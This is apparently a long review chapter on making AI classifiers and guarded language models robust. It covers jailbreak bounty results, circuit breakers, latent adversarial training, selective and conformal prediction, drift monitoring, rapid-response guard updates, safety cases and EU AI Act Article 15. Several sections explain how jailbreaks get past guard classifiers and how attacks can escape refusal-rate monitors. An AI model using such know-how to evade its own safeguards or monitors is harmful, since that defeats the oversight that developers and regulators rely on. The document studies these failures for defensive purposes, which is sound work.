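Most of these claims come from the developer. Anthropic also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new guards and agreed that they were very strong. AISI's own findings are less flattering. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But the safeguards against biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time to break in one model as in another released six months earlier.

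### Hardening the language model itself

A guard classifier protects a model only when the two run together. Anyone who downloads an open model or steals a closed one can run it without the guard, which is one reason to make the model itself resistant to misuse.

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, seems to add little protection against determined testers. Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the prompts from their first bounty programme. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and one with safety training to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The testers wrote these prompts to get past the classifiers, so prompts aimed at the unguarded models would probably have succeeded more often.

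Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the model's internal states instead of training it to refuse. The developer runs the original model and a trainable copy on the same texts. On harmful texts, training penalises the copy if its activations point in a similar direction to the original's. On harmless texts, it penalises any difference between the two models' activations. If training succeeds, the model's output becomes incoherent when it starts to produce harmful content. Like a guard, this method works across different phrasings of a request but is specific to the harmful content in its training data.

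Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in the same year for failures that developers have not found, goes back to the minimum over a maximum. Activations, unlike words, are numbers, so the developer can limit the size of a change δ to them:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ].

Here h is the first part of the network, g is the rest, and θ contains the parameters of both. Searching for the worst δ takes much less computation than searching over words, and it can reach internal states that no known prompt produces. Some of those states may be impossible to produce with any text, so training on them would be wasted effort. Re-evaluations found that both methods were considerably less robust against adaptive attacks than their first results suggested.

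Newer work trains the attacker along with the model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) continuously trains one language model to rewrite requests and another to answer them. The attacker is rewarded for making a harmful request pass as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful, so the defender cannot do well by refusing everything. Making the defender produce gibberish earns the attacker no reward. The resulting models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, resisted strong adaptive attacks better than earlier hardened models, though Paulus and colleagues still describe the state of the art as far from robust.

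### Does hardening improve as models grow?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied this with text classifiers, for which success is easy to define. They fine-tuned models with 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters on tasks such as spam detection, then attacked the models by adding a few optimised tokens to the text.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, increasing the number of parameters from 124 million to 6.7 billion made the attack more successful.

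Adversarial training helped at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because they use more to process each example.

The researchers then tested attacks that the training had not covered. Training on a strong attack protected models of all sizes against a weaker one. When the attacker made a modest change, inserting the tokens shortly before the end of the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker made a larger change and inserted the tokens at the beginning, no model reliably kept its robustness, although the researchers ran this compute-intensive test only once per model.

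For each model size, they also plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's computation doubles the computation the attacker needs. Every slope was below 1, and the slopes were lower when the attack was new. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much computation only doubles the amount the attacker needs.

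For larger models, however, the whole line moved in the defender's favour. If this continues, attacking a large enough hardened model will take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates a long way from spam filters and assumes that attackers don't find more efficient algorithms. Howe and colleagues did not test hardening combined with guards, and they suggest measuring how much each layer adds as both sides use more compute.

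## Abstaining, monitoring and updating after release

Hardening and guards leave some errors, so operators need a plan for inputs the classifier may get wrong. The system can decline to answer, operators can watch for changes in its inputs, and developers can update it when somebody finds a new attack.

### Declining uncertain inputs

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. It is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use alongside a measure of abstention. Testers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 of 100 answers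 have an average confidence of 90% but only 80% are right, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 60% and 55% are right. The error is

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A common fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If two classes score 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88%. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers that to 73%.

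In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and a threshold makes it decline 200 inputs, including 70 of the errors. Coverage is 80%, and selective risk falls from 10% to 30/800, or 3.75%. Repeating this calculation for every threshold gives the curve of selective risk against coverage.

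Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let the user choose the error rate and then look for the threshold that gives the most coverage. For CIFAR-10, they sorted about 5,000 labelled images by confidence and tried 13 thresholds by repeated halving. At each one, they counted the errors *k* among the *m* accepted images and solved

sum over j from 0 to k of C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m−j) = 0.001/13

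for b, the highest true error rate that still fits the count. Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of m. With no errors, the left side is (1 − b)^m, as in the 3/n rule. Dividing 0.001 by 13 allows for the 13 attempts, so the chance that the final bound is too low stays under 0.1%.

The table shows the coverage they got on separate test images.

| Guaranteed error rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
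| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| 10% | not needed | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| 20% | not needed | 77.8% | 86.8% |

The CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of only 6.5% without abstaining, so it could reach 5% by declining one image in 25. On the harder tasks, reaching an error rate of 2% required declining about three-quarters of the images. These networks are old, and a more accurate one would decline fewer images. The guarantee applies only to the average error rate over accepted inputs from the same distribution.

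The accuracy-coverage curve is best when a classifier ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. If its overall accuracy is *a*, it can then answer a share *a* of inputs without a mistake, and at a higher coverage *c* its accuracy is *a/c*. With 80% accuracy overall, that is 100% at a coverage of 80% and 89% at a coverage of 90%. Real classifiers fall short of this because some inputs are ambiguous, the model is limited, and it ranks some errors above correct answers.

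Better calibration does little to improve the ranking. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the probabilities much more accurate but left the gap to the ideal curve almost unchanged, because rescaling rarely changes the order of the inputs. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most. Training the classifier jointly with its option to decline can also help. In one image experiment in *SelectiveNet* (2019), this lowered the error rate at 85% coverage from 0.70% to 0.60%.

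Abstention works less well under distribution shift, when it would be most useful. As Rabanser and Papernot corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily, the accuracy-coverage curve fell further below the ideal. The classifier was more often confidently wrong, so a confidence threshold no longer separated the easy inputs from the hard ones.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of declining, a system can return a set of classes that is likely to include the right one. Conformal prediction builds such sets around any existing classifier and, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, needs no assumptions about the model. Its guarantee is

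probability that the set contains the true class ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the user will accept. The guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that any ordering of them all is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled calibration images and accepts an error rate of 10%.

1. Give each calibration image a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to its true class. A high score means the classifier did badly.
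2. Sort the scores and take number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, counting from the smallest. Say it is 0.83.
3. For a new image, include every class whose own score is at most 0.83, which means every class with a probability of at least 17%.

If the classifier gives a new image 55% for "cat", 30% for "dog" and 10% for "fox", the set is {cat, dog}. The system might act when the set has one class and otherwise send the image to a person.

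The score for the new image's true class brings the number of scores to 100. Leaving ties aside, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true class exactly when the score is among the lowest 90, which happens with a probability of 90%.

That 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the true class, not the share of inputs answered. With 99 calibration images, the coverage of any one threshold typically differs from 90% by about three points, and more images reduce the difference. The classifier can also handle one group of inputs badly while the average still holds. If 90% of patients are adults whose sets always contain the right diagnosis, the guarantee holds even if every child's set is wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty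 Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions. Because the guarantee is only an average, a system that acts only on one-class sets has no guarantee of being right 90% of the time on those.

After a shift, the new example is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (2026) notes that new scores then tend to be larger than the calibration scores, so the prediction sets contain the true class too rarely. If 25% of true classes now score above the threshold of 0.83, coverage is 75%, and the procedure does not detect the shortfall.

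Developers can correct for known kinds of shift, such as covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes the main remedy, which weights each calibration example by how common its kind of input is now relative to the calibration data. If children made up 20% of the calibration images but make up 50% of patients now, each child's image gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each adult's gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The developer then sets the threshold from the weighted scores, so the coverage will be wrong if the weights are.

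*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) lists other approaches. Some handle label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. Others use sets that remain valid for a range of distributions, and others are designed for data that arrive over time. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tries to measure and reduce the loss of coverage when the developer has only unlabelled data from the new distribution. Weighting helps little against an attacker, who chooses the new distribution and can change it after the developer has estimated the weights.

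### Detecting unusual and altered inputs

A classifier trained on three diseases cannot correctly label a fourth, however confident it is. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag such inputs by measuring how much they differ from the training data. One common design measures how far the network's internal features for an input are from those typical of each class, and rejects the input if it is too far from all of them. Developers can set the distance limit so that the detector rejects, say, 5% of ordinary inputs, but they cannot set in advance the share of unusual inputs it will miss, because that also depends on which unusual inputs it receives.

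Many researchers hoped that detecting adversarial examples would likewise be easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. He counts a detector as robust on an image if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either rejects it or classifies it correctly. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

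1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for a version it does not reject, and return the class it gives to that version.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must have classified it correctly. The argument works for any measure of distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

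This classifier is useless in practice, because searching the whole neighbourhood of an image is infeasible for a large network. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power at inference. A claim of 90% robust detection at 8/255 should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of 90% robust classification at 4/255. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255.

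Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% against L2 changes of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector's designers claimed it could resist changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. Most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks, the same mistake made with ten earlier detectors that were broken in 2017.

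The result does not prove these claims false, because unlimited search at inference time might help classifiers a great deal, though there is little sign of it. Results with proofs fit the theory well. One certified classifier reached 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. Letting a defence reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the distance it can cover, which is useful but much less than many designers had claimed. The theorem requires a proper distance measure, so it does not cover patches as researchers usually define them, or the guards on language models, which have no perturbation set.

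### Watching for drift

Drift is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. Operators can monitor input statistics, such as image brightness or message length, and output statistics, such as how often the classifier chooses each class or declines to answer. Both are available immediately. Accuracy is more informative than either, but measuring it requires correct labels, which may be slow to arrive. For example, a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

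To set an alarm, operators record each measurement over a normal period and decide how large a departure should trigger it. For example, Anthropic's latest weapons guard refused about 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, a day with a million exchanges would have 500 refusals on average, with a standard deviation of about √500, or 22, if refusals occur independently. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off below 433 or above 567 refusals that day.

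When the system is stable, such an alarm goes off by chance on about 0.27% of days, or about once a year. An operator who tracks 20 unrelated measurements this way would get a false alarm about every 19 days. Real traffic also varies by weekday and season, so a limit that allows only for chance variation is usually too tight.

Measurements without labels can raise false alarms or miss real failures. A flu outbreak changes how often a medical classifier answers "flu" without making it less accurate, while an attack that gets past a guard doesn't increase the number of refusals. Average confidence is also a poor alarm because classifiers can stay confident as they become less accurate.

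Operators can shorten the wait for labels by having people check a random sample. Suppose they check 400 answers a week from a classifier that is normally 95% accurate. The standard deviation of the weekly figure is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 1.1 percentage points,

so a three-deviation alarm goes off below about 91.7%. If accuracy drops to 93%, which means 40% more errors, the alarm has only about a 15% chance of going off in any one week. Checking more answers or combining several weeks would detect the drop sooner. Random checks do little against a rare attack, because few of the checked answers will come from it.

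### Fast updates as a goal

*Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, a position paper from Princeton, argues that researchers should stop judging a defence only by how one fixed model performs. New kinds of attack will keep appearing, and even the best of the 16 image defences in MultiRobustBench collapsed against some attack. A defence should therefore come with a fast way to update the model. The paper calls a defence resilient if it meets four conditions:

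- Error on attacks it has already met stays below a limit.
- Error on a brand-new attack stays below a second, looser limit.
- Within a set time after the new attack appears, error on that attack falls below the first limit too.
- Accuracy on unaltered inputs stays high throughout.

The second condition means that fast updating supplements general robustness and does not fully replace it.

Learning from attacks on a live system is difficult. The defender sees the altered input but not the original or the correct class. An attacker who knows that the system learns from its inputs can feed it examples that damage it (poisoning). Training on new attacks can also make a network less resistant to old ones, and adversarial training normally needs many examples. The position paper therefore proposes starting with an easier problem, in which the defender finds out the new perturbation set, for example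 from a published paper. The defender can then generate attacks on labelled training images, which avoids missing labels and poisoning.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, built a defence for this easier problem. They start with an adversarially trained network and fine-tune it briefly each time a new attack appears. To limit forgetting, they add a penalty to the loss:

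λ × average over x of [ max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ],

where C(x) is the perturbation set in use, h gives the network's class scores, and λ sets the penalty's weight. They proved that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move these scores, apart from a sampling error. Keeping the scores steady should therefore help with both old and new attacks.

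On CIFAR-10, they introduced four attacks in turn: L2 changes, a spatial distortion, L-infinity changes and recolouring. Forgetting was severe without the penalty. Fine-tuning on the spatial distortion alone cut accuracy under the L2 attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.2%. The table shows results after all four attacks had been introduced. Union accuracy counts only images classified correctly under every attack.

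| Training | Unaltered images | Union accuracy | Hours for the last update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.5% | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| Sampling from all known attacks | 86.6% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| Sampling from all known attacks, with penalty | 87.6% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
| Worst known attack for each image | 83.6% | 36.0% | 8.5 |
| Retraining from scratch, worst attack for each image | 84.3% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

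Continuing to train on old attacks did more to prevent forgetting than the penalty did, and the two worked best together. The combination came within three points of the slowest method and took about an eighteenth of the time for the last update. But the penalty roughly doubled the initial training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours. Over all four stages, the combination took about as long as fine-tuning on the worst known attack without a penalty, which gave slightly higher union accuracy. The combination's advantage is a shorter wait after each new attack. On the two other datasets, retraining from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning. Even the best network in the table fails on more than 60% of images when the attacker can choose among four attacks the network has trained on.

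### Learning from one jailbreak

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a guard, a classifier that screens a language model's inputs, could learn to stop a jailbreaking strategy after seeing it succeed once. The tests used six known strategies and a new variant of each against three guarded language models. For each observed jailbreak, a separate language model wrote up to 1,000 similar ones for other harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the guard on these and on harmless conversations, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

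Fine-tuning the guard on one example of each strategy cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants it had not been trained on. Without the generated examples, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when the full number of generated examples was used. A defence that wrote text-matching filters did well on the original strategies but much worse on the variants. The fine-tuned guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, though Peng and colleagues suspect that this figure looks better because the training conversations came from the same collection as the test.

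The tests were milder than real use because nobody designed an attack against the updated guard. Peng and colleagues concede that attackers who know how the updating works may find ways to exploit it. They also assume the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and rely on an automated judge to do so.

Developers update guards after release, as Anthropic did after the bypass that led to Fable 5's two-week suspension. A fix that takes hours to train can evidently take much longer to reach users because of testing and official approval.

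### The first victims

An update does not help people harmed before its release, which is one objection to relying on updates. Suppose a new jailbreak produces 50 harmful answers a day, the developer takes two days to notice it, and training and releasing a fix takes another day. The jailbreak would produce 150 harmful answers in total. If the fix took only an hour, the total would still be about 102, because 100 of them would occur before the developer noticed the jailbreak.

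Peng and colleagues accept that fast updates may not be enough when one harmful answer can directly cause serious damage, but they argue that many kinds of misuse don't work this way. An attacker may need many answers over a long period, which gives the developer time to step in. People may also try a new jailbreak on trivial requests before anyone uses it for dangerous ones, and paid bounties encourage well-meaning testers to report what they find.

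Updating a classifier after release works well against spam, because each failure does little harm and the sender has to keep sending. It is less effective against people seeking help with weapons. An attacker who needs ten answers might collect them in an afternoon, well before a developer who takes two days to notice can respond. For that kind of misuse, the classifier has to stop most new attacks the first time they are tried, because updating can only limit how often an attack works after that.

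## How evidence is assembled to approve a system for use

Developers who have tested, hardened and monitored a classifier still have to persuade somebody, such as a regulator or their own safety board, that it is fit to use. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Its writers break that claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each one, such as a test result or a proof. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case.

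AMLAS, a method from the University of York, adapts safety cases to machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Engineers analyse the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements fall on the learned component.
2. They translate those requirements into measurable ones for performance and robustness.
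3. They collect three separate sets of data, for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Developers train the model and record why they made each important choice.
5. People independent of the developers check every requirement with at least one test or proof.
6. Engineers install the model in the system, test the two together and monitor them in use.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for part of an emergency brake that protects pedestrians, and lists 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

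AMLAS does not set the acceptable level of risk, so engineers have to take it from another source, such as an existing standard, the performance of the system they are replacing, or the views of experts and users.

### A case for a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a car reads speed-limit signs and keeps to the limit it reads. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30, though both count as one error in an accuracy score. The main claim could therefore be:

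*In the stated operating conditions, the classifier reads a sign as a higher limit than the true one at most once in 10,000 signs.*

The figure is invented. The case would also need a limit on readings that are too low, because a classifier that always output "30" would rarely cause speeding but would be useless.

The operating conditions could be limited to one country's signs and one model of camera, with ranges from an example by Hawkins and colleagues. That example has 43 sign classes, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather, and eight levels of obstruction, up to 70% of the sign. The case might then look like this.

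| Sub-claim | Supporting evidence | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The data cover the operating conditions | A count of images for each combination of conditions | Conditions nobody listed, such as faded paint |
| Dangerous misreadings are rare enough | 30,000 independent test signs without one | Some combinations may be much worse than average |
| Tiny pixel changes do not alter the answer | Proofs around a sample of test images | Rain and stickers make larger changes |
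| Bad weather does not push errors above the limit | Tests on real and simulated rain, fog and snow | Simulated weather may differ from real weather |
| Stickers cannot make the car speed up | An adaptive attack by a separate team | Attacks the team did not think of |
| The car reacts safely outside its operating conditions | Light sensors, input monitors and a handover to the driver | Unusual inputs that look normal to the monitors |
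| The installed classifier works as well as it did in tests | Track tests, then trials on the road without control of the car | Situations too rare to occur in the trials |

The 30,000 signs come from the 3/n rule. They support the claim about the average, but there are

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

combinations of conditions, so an even spread gives fewer than two images for each. Showing that the error rate is below 1% in every combination would take about 300 failure-free tests of each, or five million in all. The case can still claim a low average, but it has to explain why sparse data for, say, a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain at dawn is acceptable.

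AMLAS keeps the verification data hidden from the developers because a developer who sees a failing image can train the model to get that image right without removing the wider fault. The argument for general defences is similar. Hiding the data makes this harder, but the data are still a fixed set, so they do not replace testing against an attacker who adapts to the finished model.

The proofs are probably the weakest support for the main claim. Hawkins and colleagues note that a guarantee against pixel changes below 0.06 gives a user little information about robustness in rain. Even these limited proofs may be unavailable, since no tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties in the 2026 verification competition. Proofs are more useful when a network's inputs are physical quantities, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, because a range of distances or speeds describes real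 situations.

The rest of the car can narrow some of the gaps. In an example about pedestrians, Hawkins and colleagues have the system take the majority answer over several camera frames. If the sign classifier classifies 80% of frames correctly and its errors are independent, at least three of five frames will be right 94% of the time. But a sticker appears in every frame, so the errors it causes are not independent and voting gives little protection.

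The team largely decides whether the safety case considers adversarial stickers at all. AMLAS defines robustness as good performance on inputs that differ from the training data but are similar to them, such as those caused by flooded roads or sensor failure. It mentions adversarial behaviour as one possible source of bad inputs and includes security requirements only where they affect safety. A sticker that makes a car speed up clearly affects safety, but AMLAS provides no threat model and does not require an adaptive attack. A team could follow every stage and still rely on weak tests, because AMLAS lists DeepXplore as an example of verification evidence, and the measure DeepXplore uses, neuron coverage, is a poor guide to whether tests find defects.

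### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and puts its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* of the Act requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the article suggests redundancy and backup plans for this. For cybersecurity, it requires measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article itself specifies no perturbation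 set, test or minimum score.

These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to two dates:

- December 2, 2027 for listed uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, biometrics and law enforcement
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

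A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, though special provisions apply to public authorities.

The traffic-sign classifier would probably count as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's May 2026 draft treats lane assistance as a safety component because its failure could endanger people. But for cars and aircraft, the Act as passed in 2024 applies Article 15 only indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take the article's requirements into account when writing those sectors' rules. Sector guidance therefore matters more for those sectors.

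The survey *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, as the agency's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning. The concept paper covers Level 1 applications, which assist a human, and sets out a roadmap towards a framework for trustworthy AI. Starting with Level 1 is cautious, because a person can still catch some of the errors, but it leaves out the harder case of a system that acts alone.

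### The missing standards

The Act relies on harmonised standards to define "appropriate" in terms engineers can check. Once the EU has listed such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that this standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. No harmonised standard does this yet for Article 15.

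The relevant drafts belong to a series called the *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN's entry for the series describes the part on accuracy and robustness as "high-level horizontal requirements" with a method for fitting them to particular applications. StandICT.eu's page lists a separate part on accuracy, which is not specific to any sector. Judging by these descriptions, the standards probably won't set a minimum robust accuracy for traffic signs, for example. The new legal dates are fixed, so the high-risk duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

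### ISO/IEC 24029 and the NIST taxonomy

Two parts of the international series ISO/IEC 24029 deal more directly with the methods. The first, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess a neural network's robustness, which roughly correspond to measuring error rates on samples, proving properties and trying the system out. The second, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods. In the traffic-sign case, it could help a team justify its choice of verifier and property. Its stated scope does not include deciding how robust a network has to be, and following it creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

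In NIST AI 100-2, the US guide to adversarial machine learning, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which helps in defining the threat model. They list three broad groups of attacks on systems that predict or classify: evasion (which includes adversarial examples), poisoning, and attacks on privacy. For generative systems, they add a fourth group, misuse.

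A team could go through this list and write down which attacks apply to its sign classifier and what evidence it has that the classifier resists each one. That would expose an omission such as poisoned training photographs, which the table above does not cover. It would not show that the defences work, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that many lack proof.

### Named attacks, a process or a measured level?

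None of these texts makes the mistake of requiring a score against one known attack, but none requires evidence of general robustness either.

| Text | Attacks named | What it asks for | Required level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMLAS | No particular attack | A six-stage process with independent checks | Comes from outside the method |
| Article 15 | Adversarial examples, poisoning, attacks on confidentiality | Suitable measures and declared accuracy | "Appropriate" |
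| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Not part of its stated scope | A method for using formal proofs | Not part of its stated scope |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Evasion, poisoning, privacy, misuse | Nothing, because it is voluntary guidance | None |

Article 15 describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Read literally, this includes any attack algorithm and any perturbation set, but the evidence a provider offers may be much narrower. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page suggests yes-or-no checks for compliance, such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness test reports. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy could pass both checks if the provider had reported those results.

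### Should the thresholds stay open?

One reason to leave acceptable error rates open is that a rate that is fine for a spam filter could be deadly in a car. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, therefore proposes criteria for adjusting robustness and other controls in proportion to the risk.

Fixed numbers also become outdated. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44% in 2018 and 74% in 2024, so a legal minimum of 60% would have been unattainable at first and undemanding by 2024. They can misdirect developers too. A legal minimum for resistance to L-infinity attacks alone would have favoured the network that Kang and colleagues trained on larger pixel changes, although that network did worse against unseen attacks. Hawkins and colleagues similarly warn against relying on any single measure.

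When a rule sets no threshold, the provider can choose the attack, the acceptable result and often the tester. Such self-assessments have a poor record, as re-evaluations with AutoAttack showed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) also finds shortcomings in Article 15 when comparing it with machine-learning research, and is intended to inform the missing standards and benchmarks.

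Leaving the number out of the law also moves the decision to people the public may not be able to identify. According to the European Ombudsman, one complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the standards committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of the committee's working groups. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make standards development more transparent.

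Assessors sometimes compare a system with people instead of requiring a fixed level of performance. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system for eye disease that misclassified urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times on the same cases. But specialists vary, so somebody still has to decide which of them the system should match. The comparison also doesn't measure resistance to attacks, because a change to the input that fools the classifier may not affect a doctor at all.

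The arguments for open thresholds are good reasons not to set one number for every system, but much weaker reasons to reject common rules for measurement. Regulators could leave the acceptable level to each sector and still require a stated threat model, an adaptive attack by an independent team and publication of the result. Article 15 already calls on the Commission to encourage methods of measurement, so such requirements would fit the law as written. Without common rules, the first providers to come under the article in December 2027 will have to choose their own tests and argue that the results are "appropriate".
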